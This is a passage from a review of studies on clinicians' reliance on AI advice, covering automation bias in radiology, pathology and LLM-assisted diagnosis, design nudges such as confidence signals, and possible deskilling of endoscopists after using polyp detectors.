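Of the radiologists, 27.5 per cent accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3 per cent rejected both. Gaube and colleagues call the first group susceptible and the second critical. But each radiologist saw only two wrong diagnoses, and if each had an even chance of accepting either one, about a quarter would accept both and about a quarter would reject both. The figures are therefore poor evidence that some radiologists are consistently easier to mislead. The other doctors did worse, with 41.7 per cent accepting both and 17.3 per cent rejecting both.

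Doctors could agree with the advice in one step but had to supply another diagnosis to disagree, which may have made agreement look more common. The researchers counted any disagreement with wrong advice as correct, whatever the doctor proposed instead, and this may have made accuracy look better. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so some of these doctors might have made the same mistakes alone.

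### Pathologists against the clock

A radiologist who accepts or rejects a diagnosis gives a clear answer. Pathologists often estimate a number instead, and advice can shift their estimate a little or a lot. One example is the percentage of cells in a tissue sample that are cancerous. A genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work, so if the estimate is too high, the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

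Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate this percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated it again while shown a prediction from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

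The system reduced participants' average error but also led to new mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7 per cent), a participant who had been right alone followed the system to the wrong side. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong alone followed it to the right side. These changes therefore added slightly more errors than they corrected at the threshold used to decide whether to run the test. Some changes of both kinds might have happened anyway, because people seldom give exactly the same number when they estimate the same image twice. The experiment could not show how many, because no group repeated the task without the system.

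Most of the system's influence took the form of smaller shifts. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen, and researchers can measure it by how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

If a pathologist's first estimate is 40 per cent, the system's is 20 and the pathologist's final estimate is 30, the weight given to the system's estimate is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related measure that always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51.

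Meeting the system halfway is sensible if the pathologist and the system are about equally good and make different mistakes. A move from 60 to 50 per cent also leaves the sample well above the threshold. But if the pathologist correctly estimates 30 per cent and the system estimates 14, meeting halfway gives 22, and a sample that is good enough for the test appears not to be. The participants gave the system less weight when its estimate was worse than their own, but they still moved towards it.

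| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the system | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight given to the system's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers changed to wrong ones | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 answers | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Participants relied on the system more under time pressure. This was reasonable because they did worse alone when hurried, and the system made up most of the difference. They changed correct answers to wrong ones no more often than they did without time pressure. When they did, their estimates were further from the truth, but with only 19 widely scattered answers in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of samples still waiting.

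More experienced participants relied on the system less, which would protect them from its errors but could make them miss some of its good advice. The system also raised participants' average confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5. Added confidence can come from trust in the AI rather than from looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a rating sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Those who kept their rating but became more confident mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

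### A trial with 106,000 women

The experiments gave professionals a system that was often wrong, while the MASAI trial tested one under working conditions in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The software sorted the mammograms by risk, sent those with high scores to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90 per cent went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

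*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The figures for cancers found at screening per 1,000 women come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
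| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do. *Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between rounds or within two years of the last round. If a reader overlooks a cancer because the AI did not mark it, doctors may later diagnose it as an interval cancer. The interval cancer rate was slightly lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase as large as 20 per cent, the limit the researchers had set.

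This can be true even though the sensitivity of Taib's readers fell by almost half on the cancers the system missed. The overall effect depends largely on how many cancers the system misses, as in the team-accuracy formula. Suppose a system marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. If the readers' sensitivity on those ten falls from 71 to 39 per cent, they lose about three cancers. They can make up the loss if the marks raise their sensitivity on the other 90 by about four percentage points. In Taib's test set, the system missed 35 per cent of the cancers. At that rate, readers would lose about 11 in every 100 cancers and would need a gain of about 17 points on the rest to make up the loss.

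Taib and colleagues compared each reader with herself, whereas MASAI compared two ways of organising a screening programme. Part of the benefit in MASAI may have come from the sorting, which sent the riskiest mammograms to two readers who knew the mammograms were risky. Individual radiologists could have shown automation bias throughout the trial even though the programme found more cancers. Gommers and colleagues' main results do not separate out the mammograms on which the software was wrong, so we can't use them to work out how often automation bias occurred.

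The rise in sensitivity, which the trial measured as the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives a margin of error for that difference of 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Some may be cancers that doctors can now treat a round earlier, as screening is meant to allow. Others may be *overdiagnosis*, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths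 from breast cancer.

The study did not test whether radiologists who had worked with the software could still read images as well without it, or whether trainees who start with it will learn to read as well without it. It covered one system in one country. Programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers after introducing AI, but neither randomised the women.

A system can also change after it has passed a trial. Hall quotes an editorial on the eye-tracking study in which the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of images from its own population. In their daily work, radiologists have little more chance of noticing such a change than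 the nurses had with the sepsis alert.

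## Physicians who consult language models

A physician who asks a language model for a diagnosis has more to check than a radiologist with a marked mammogram. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and answer in prose. Suppose she describes a man with tiredness, weight loss and low sodium in his blood, and the model suggests adrenal failure and explains how it fits all three findings. Every sentence may be true, yet the reply may leave out his cough and forty years of smoking, which make lung cancer a serious possibility. To notice the omission, she has to consider what else could explain his symptoms, which she would have had to do without the model too.

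Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because checking diagnostic advice may take much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis, so physicians can't readily tell when to accept it. He calls this a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes earlier research consistent with it, in which people deferred to a system more as its output became harder to verify.

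Physicians also usually choose whether to consult a model, whereas an alert appears whether they want it or not. Many do consult one. A March 2026 Doximity report, cited in eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, found that 74 per cent of physicians used AI of some kind every day.

### Wrong advice to trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They tested whether physicians who choose to consult a language model, and have learned about its weaknesses, still follow its mistakes. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

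Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case, use conventional medical resources, or do both. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 physicians. For the other 22, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, judging the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

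| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both groups had sound advice on three of the cases. If they did equally well on those, the errors in the advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. The drop may have been larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, because opening it was optional.

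The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. In an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians scored 42.6 per cent with conventional resources and 71.4 per cent when they could also use GPT-4o. If the errors in the later trial lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the physicians still scored about 62 per cent on those cases. The two trials had different participants and perhaps different cases, so this comparison proves little. But a flawed recommendation can still contain useful evidence or a sensible next test, so a physician who does worse with it than with a good one may still do at least as well as she would alone.

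The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had been through it. Untrained physicians who saw the same errors might also have lost 14 points, which would mean the training gave no protection, or they might have lost 30, which would mean it prevented more than half the loss. To find out, researchers would have to assign some physicians to the training and others to a waiting list, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. Skitka's flight-simulator research compared two kinds of training, and students who learned about both kinds of error followed about a third fewer wrong instructions.

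The same gap weakens a more optimistic claim from the earlier trial, whose abstract presents its result as evidence of a "critical need for AI education". Everyone in that trial had also been trained, so it measured the effect of access to GPT-4o on trained physicians but not the effect of the training.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

In their next trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases each, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues beside them.

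The first cue was an *accuracy anchor*, a figure at the top of the panel for how often ChatGPT had been right on standard medical test sets, meant to give physicians a realistic expectation before they read anything. The second was a number and a colour showing confidence in the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave the recommendation a confidence rating, and the software averaged the ratings. The colour was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 per cent, and green at 100 per cent.

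Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 per cent. Ratings of 95, 90 and 70 from three models average 85, so the physician sees a red signal. Ratings of 96, 95 and 94 average 95, so she sees an orange one. One overconfident model has less effect on an averaged rating, which is why the researchers used three from different companies.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging for a screen change that requires no extra training, but it is an average over all six cases. A hospital would need to know separately how the cues affected physicians' responses to wrong advice and to right advice.

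If the whole benefit came from the three wrong recommendations, the cues raised scores by about 15 points on each of those and had no effect on the others. The same average could also come from a gain of 20 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on right advice, because a warning light can discourage physicians from following a sound recommendation. Half the advice in the trial was wrong, so both possibilities would produce almost the same average score. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten is wrong, the cues would raise the average score by 1.5 points in the first case and lower it by 2.5 in the second.

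The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, and a second model may easily notice flaws of that kind. When a model makes its own mistake, other models that learned from similar text may make it too, and then rate the wrong answer highly. The physician would then see a reassuring colour on bad advice. She might follow the light as readily as she would have followed the recommendation, since the light is itself a decision aid.

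A hospital or its software supplier could produce such signals by sending each recommendation to two or three other models. This would mean sharing patients' details with several companies or running several models on the hospital's own computers. The accuracy anchor is cheaper but harder to get right. Epic's published figures for its sepsis model were well above what the Michigan researchers found, so a hospital would do better to measure a model's accuracy on its own patients and repeat the measurement when the model changes. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the anchor contributed anything.

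### When the advice is good and physicians gain little

In Qazi's trial with 44 physicians, participants used advice they should have rejected. American physicians in another trial had the opposite problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4.

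Physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, and the adjusted difference could have been anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases themselves, its median score was 92 per cent, well above that of the physicians who had access to it. All of those physicians whose chat logs survived had used it.

One possible reason is that some physicians got poorer answers because they asked poorer questions. The researchers refined their question to the model over several rounds, whereas the physicians had no training in how to ask, and 28 per cent of them had used such a model at most once before. Another is that some physicians may have received the right answer and dismissed it, which would be algorithm aversion. A better way to put the case to the model, perhaps a fixed prompt built into the hospital's software,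 would help the first group but not the second. The trial did not establish how common either problem was.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. A correct final diagnosis earned two points, while the three candidate diagnoses and the evidence for and against them earned up to fifteen. A model that writes out evidence at length may therefore outscore a busy physician who names the right disease but notes only two supporting findings. The model's score came from only three attempts at six cases, so its 16-point lead over physicians with conventional resources could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

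Goh and colleagues also studied decisions about treatment and further tests in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial with 92 practising physicians. GPT-4 did help in this trial, though modestly.

### What newer models have changed

The models have since improved a great deal. A 2026 study in *Science* led by Peter Brodeur tested o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to epocrates, its median score on cases about managing patients was 89 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for physicians who had GPT-4 and 34 per cent for physicians with conventional resources. In September 2026, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* compared physicians with newer models on about 150 primary-care cases. On choosing tests, four general-purpose models scored between 72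 and 90 out of 100, and the physicians scored 67. On initial treatment, the models scored between 63 and 87, and the physicians scored 61.

These comparisons use cases that somebody has already investigated and written up. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a study of 21 models found that they did well with complete information but were weaker at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. A physician meeting a patient for the first time is also missing information.

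Recent trials of people using models have been more favourable than the first Goh trial, though better models don't automatically produce better physicians. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. In Qazi's earlier trial of Pakistani physicians, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points. The participants in both trials had much more room to improve than Goh's physicians, who scored 74 per cent unaided. GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the Pakistani physicians using it, so they too left some of its good advice unused.

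Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied conditions closer to an ordinary appointment in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it.

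As a control, the assistant also produced suggestions in the other consultations, where the doctors couldn't see them. Comparing these hidden suggestions with the doctors' decisions shows how often a doctor would have agreed with a suggestion by coincidence.

| Doctor's first diagnosis agreed with the assistant | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| When the suggestion was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
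| When the suggestion was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the assistant's suggestion was wrong but hidden, doctors still made the same mistake 40 per cent of the time, presumably because some cases misled doctors and software alike. We therefore cannot attribute all 29 wrong diagnoses in the bottom row to automation bias. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement with it by roughly 17 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The rise for wrong suggestions could be due to chance, but both rises are what we would expect if doctors gave the assistant some extra weight in every case and could not tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

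The assistant seemed to help most with hard cases. Accuracy with the assistant was 44 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points lower in the easiest quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors in the same experiment had got wrong. If those doctors were just unlucky with a case, the next ones to see it would tend to do better with or without an assistant. The loss on easy cases may be partly an artefact for the same reason. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

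### Who gives an opinion first

A better-organised exchange might help if physicians get too little from a good model because they question it badly or dismiss its answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where its analysis matched the physician's and where it differed, and comment on each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with it before submitting an answer.

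The study tested seventy American physicians with the same cases and scoring as the first Goh trial. In one group, physicians saw the model's opinion before forming their own. In the other, they wrote their answers first, pasted them into the model with the case, and then decided whether to revise them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then model | 82% |
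| Model first, then physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, and neither was clearly better overall. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so one order could still have a smaller advantage. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

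The usual advice, which Pesapane gives trainee radiologists, is to form one's own view before looking at the machine's. This result doesn't refute that advice. The model's answers contained no planted errors, and the model alone scored higher than the unaided physicians, so physicians who relied on it would usually gain. With a weaker model, or on cases where the model is wrong, the order that encourages more reliance could easily be worse. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases after they saw the model's opinion and fell in 8 per cent.

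When the physician answered first, her answers often influenced the model, although its instructions told it to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the model had not seen a physician's answers, its list contained all three diagnoses of a physician who had worked on the same case only 3 per cent of the time. A physician who has overlooked a disease may therefore get a second opinion that omits it too, and take the agreement as confirmation. Software could avoid this by sending the model the case alone and adding the physician's answers only after the model has replied.

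Everett and colleagues credit the gain over Goh's result to the redesigned exchange, because unaided physicians and the model alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the two groups of physicians also differed. In the newer trial 39 per cent used generative AI at least weekly, while in the older one 16 per cent used a language model that often. The 75 per cent baseline is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from the first answers of physicians who later saw the model's opinion, and people sometimes improve an answer just by going back to it. A control group that reviewed its own answers without the model would have shown how much physicians improve that way.

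Both groups could see the comparison of the two views, so the trial can't isolate its effect. The model also left the comparison out in 10 per cent of cases where the physician went first. In another case the model described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever, and the physician corrected it.

### Which design features help

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their findings give little support to the most popular design feature, explanations of the system's recommendations. Explanations can increase clinicians' trust even in wrong recommendations, which can make the clinician and system perform worse together. Annotations did not protect the nurses in Morey's study either. Language models make the problem worse because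 they can write a fluent explanation for almost any diagnosis.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found, in a randomised experiment with radiology cases, that the format of a model's advice had a large effect on physicians' accuracy. The clearest gain came when the model set out its reasoning step by step. Accuracy was 5 points higher with the model's standard answer and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but either of those gains could be due to chance.

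Jackson and colleagues recommend that designers aim for "appropriate trust", which is much the same as appropriate reliance. By that standard, a useful feature has to look different when the advice is wrong. An accuracy anchor shows the same figure beside every recommendation, so it can correct a physician who trusts the model too much in general but can't help her identify a bad recommendation. A confidence signal can help her do so if the models behind it don't make the same error. Comparing two independent opinions can also direct her attention to the cases where they disagree.

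The review also found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than inexperienced ones, although results differed between studies. A hospital that tests a new display only on residents could therefore overestimate how much it will help senior physicians.

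## Endoscopists after the polyp detector is switched off

Most of the studies so far have tested professionals while a system advised them. In colonoscopy, researchers have also looked at what doctors find on days when the software is off.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the patient's large bowel, then slowly draws it back while watching the lining on a screen. She looks mainly for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, so that she can remove them. Many are only a few millimetres wide, and one may be visible for just a moment as the camera passes a fold. The usual measure of her work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

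A polyp detector analyses the video live and marks anything that might be a growth. At the Polish clinics in the best-known study of lost skill, it did this with a green box on the screen, according to Michigan Public (2025). The endoscopist still decides whether the box contains an adenoma or something harmless, and she has to steer the camera behind every fold because the detector can only mark what the camera shows.

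### What the detector adds

Sánchez describes a multicentre trial of 685 patients in which the detector raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, and another of 1,058 patients in which the rate rose from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. Much of the gain in the first trial came from adenomas of 5 mm or less, which endoscopists found in 33.7 per cent of patients with the detector and 26.5 per cent without it.

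Some later trials found no gain. In a trial of 1,373 people, reported in one of the conference abstracts in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.7 per cent of patients with the detector and 53.9 per cent without it. The high rate without the detector left less room for improvement. The detector did help them find sessile serrated lesions, precancerous growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas, in 9.0 per cent of patients, compared with 6.0 per cent without it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a trial with highly experienced endoscopists, also found no benefit.

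Polyp detectors can help endoscopists find more adenomas, but no randomised trial has shown that they reduce bowel cancers or deaths, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. The review also reports that endoscopists who use a detector remove roughly 11 to 39 per cent more polyps that are not precancerous.

### Four clinics in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared what endoscopists found without a detector before and after their clinics acquired one. Four Polish centres introduced the detector in late 2021 as part of a trial, with the detector coming on automatically on some dates and staying off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The analysis covered about three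 months on each side of the change, but left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the detector arrived to give the doctors time to get used to it.

| | Before the detector | Afterwards, detector off | Afterwards, detector on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The main comparison is between the first two columns, which cover 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (margin of error 0.53 to 0.89). That would lower a rate of 28.4 per cent to about 21.5 per cent.

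The missed adenomas were probably small. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. So the study gives no direct evidence of harm to patients, although small adenomas can grow.

The rate fell at all four centres, from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent at the one that started highest and from 21.7 to 20.9 per cent at the one that started lowest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to do less well in the next three. That could explain why the rate fell furthest at the best centre, but it doesn't explain well why it fell at all four.

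The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women endoscopists, and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 26.4 per cent, so roughly two thirds of the fall came from five people. There is no obvious reason why a detector should affect women more. Anything else that changed for those five doctors, or at their clinics, could have greatly affected the result.

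### Patients, workload and time

The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because their patients had fewer. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The new patients were a little younger (a median of 59 instead of 62), and endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones. But more of the new patients were men, who have adenomas more often. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. However, they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. If people from the waiting list had milder complaints and healthier bowels, adjusting for age and sex would not correct for that.

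The best-known criticism is that a heavier workload could have left doctors rushed or tired. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noting that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The true increase was larger, because those figures leave out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the increase may have distorted their result. They had no data on *withdrawal time*, which is how long the endoscopist takes to draw the camera back and would be the obvious check.

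*Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* provides data on fatigue from Montreal. Endoscopists with a detector found adenomas in 49.9 per cent of their first three patients of the day and 39.9 per cent of later ones. Without a detector, the rates were 39.4 and 40.9 per cent, so a long day did not hurt unaided detection. However, the analysis adjusted for withdrawal time, which would hide any effect of hurrying, and one long day differs from three months of fuller lists.

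The last column of the table also counts against the idea that the only change was that doctors got worse without the detector. If that were so, the rate with the detector on should have been at least the old 28.4 per cent, but it was 25.3 per cent. The shortfall could be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if a heavier workload or different patients had lowered detection on every day of the second period, or if doctors had begun to search less carefully on all days and the detector made up only part of the loss.

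Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from the same numbers that if using the detector makes endoscopists worse on the days they work without it, most trials will overstate its benefit, because they compare the same endoscopists with and without it. This may have inflated the results of some trials, but it can't account for the whole benefit. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* summarises a cluster-randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rates rose by 4 percentage points at the hospitals that adopted the detector and fell slightly at those that did not.

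The slight fall at hospitals without the detector also shows that detection rates can drift for other reasons. The Polish study had no clinics without a detector to show what would have happened anyway. Budzyń and colleagues kept the study period short to limit this problem, and argued that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. But if so, they were also unlikely to lose skill in that time. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

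### Lost skill or less effort

These doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without the detector in the second period, more than 80 per cent of the earlier number. Skills fade through disuse, but it would be surprising if such a small reduction in practice had undone decades of experience.

Lowered vigilance is more plausible. An endoscopist used to the green box may search less actively even on days when it can't appear. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without the AI. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen while a detector was running. Nobody tracked the Polish doctors' eyes, though, and the experiment did not test whether the habit persists once the detector is off. Marcin Romańczyk, who worked on the study, told Science in Poland that the team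 did not know whether doctors saw less without the AI or examined the bowel differently.

A third possibility is that the doctors were paying attention to something else, which Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call *skill reallocation* in a letter responding to the study. When a detector reliably spots growths, endoscopists may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. If that had happened in Poland, endoscopists there might have found more advanced adenomas, but the number they found stayed the same. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori did not choose between these explanations. They called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect was real.

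In the same correspondence, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised the opposite concern, that the study might have underestimated the damage. Its detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, and an endoscopist who waits for the detector's box may miss even more of those. Budzyń and his co-authors agreed that this was possible, because such lesions take more mental effort to find, but had no data on it.

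### Later studies

The closest attempt at replication found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without a detector, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

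| | Before | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After losing the detector, the experienced group had 0.93 times its original odds of finding such a polyp, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a fall as large as the 0.69 in the Polish study. But the two studies measured different things, so if the Polish doctors were mostly missing adenomas smaller than 5 mm, the Norwegian measure would not have shown the same loss. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the detector while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

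Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the detector, whereas the Norwegians were tested after it had been removed. A doctor who knows the detector won't be back tomorrow has more reason to start searching properly again. If that explains the different results, the decline among the Polish doctors was a lapse in vigilance and probably temporary.

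A Japanese study makes this explanation less certain, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without a detector, and showed no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years, with detectors in half of its endoscopy rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matched so that patients in the two kinds of room were similar. Endoscopists who had started with detection rates of 25 per cent or more improved even in rooms without a detector, and the others stayed about the same. Over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which might hide some loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the detector.

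The same data started a separate argument about whether detectors distract doctors from serious growths. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East pointed out that endoscopists had found more high-grade adenomas and cancers in the rooms without a detector. They suggested that the detector's boxes draw attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reported 79 high-grade adenomas without the detector and 72 with it, and 31 cancers without it and 16 with it. The groups were the same size, so the difference in adenomas is negligible. The difference in cancers is larger, but these tumours averaged about 2 cm across, and an endoscopist would be unlikely to miss one because a box had appeared elsewhere. Okumura's team is probably right that the patients differed in ways the matching had missed.

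Together, these studies suggest that lasting damage to experienced endoscopists' skills is unlikely, at least over a year or so. They don't rule out a temporary drop in vigilance while the detector is in regular use, which would matter to a patient examined on a day when it is off.

### Doctors who are still learning

In another letter about the Polish study, Kyle Lam stressed the possible effect on less experienced endoscopists. Budzyń and his co-authors agreed that the question was important and the evidence scarce. The inexperienced Norwegians provide some evidence. Their detection rate was higher after the detector's removal than at the start, but the mix of doctors had changed. The three who had started with the lowest rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. The rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, so there is no sign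 that the group learned from the detector or lost skill by using it. But some of them did so few colonoscopies that the study could have missed a modest change. They were also still gaining experience, and might have improved more without the detector.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with a detector later achieved better quality measures in their independent work than those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

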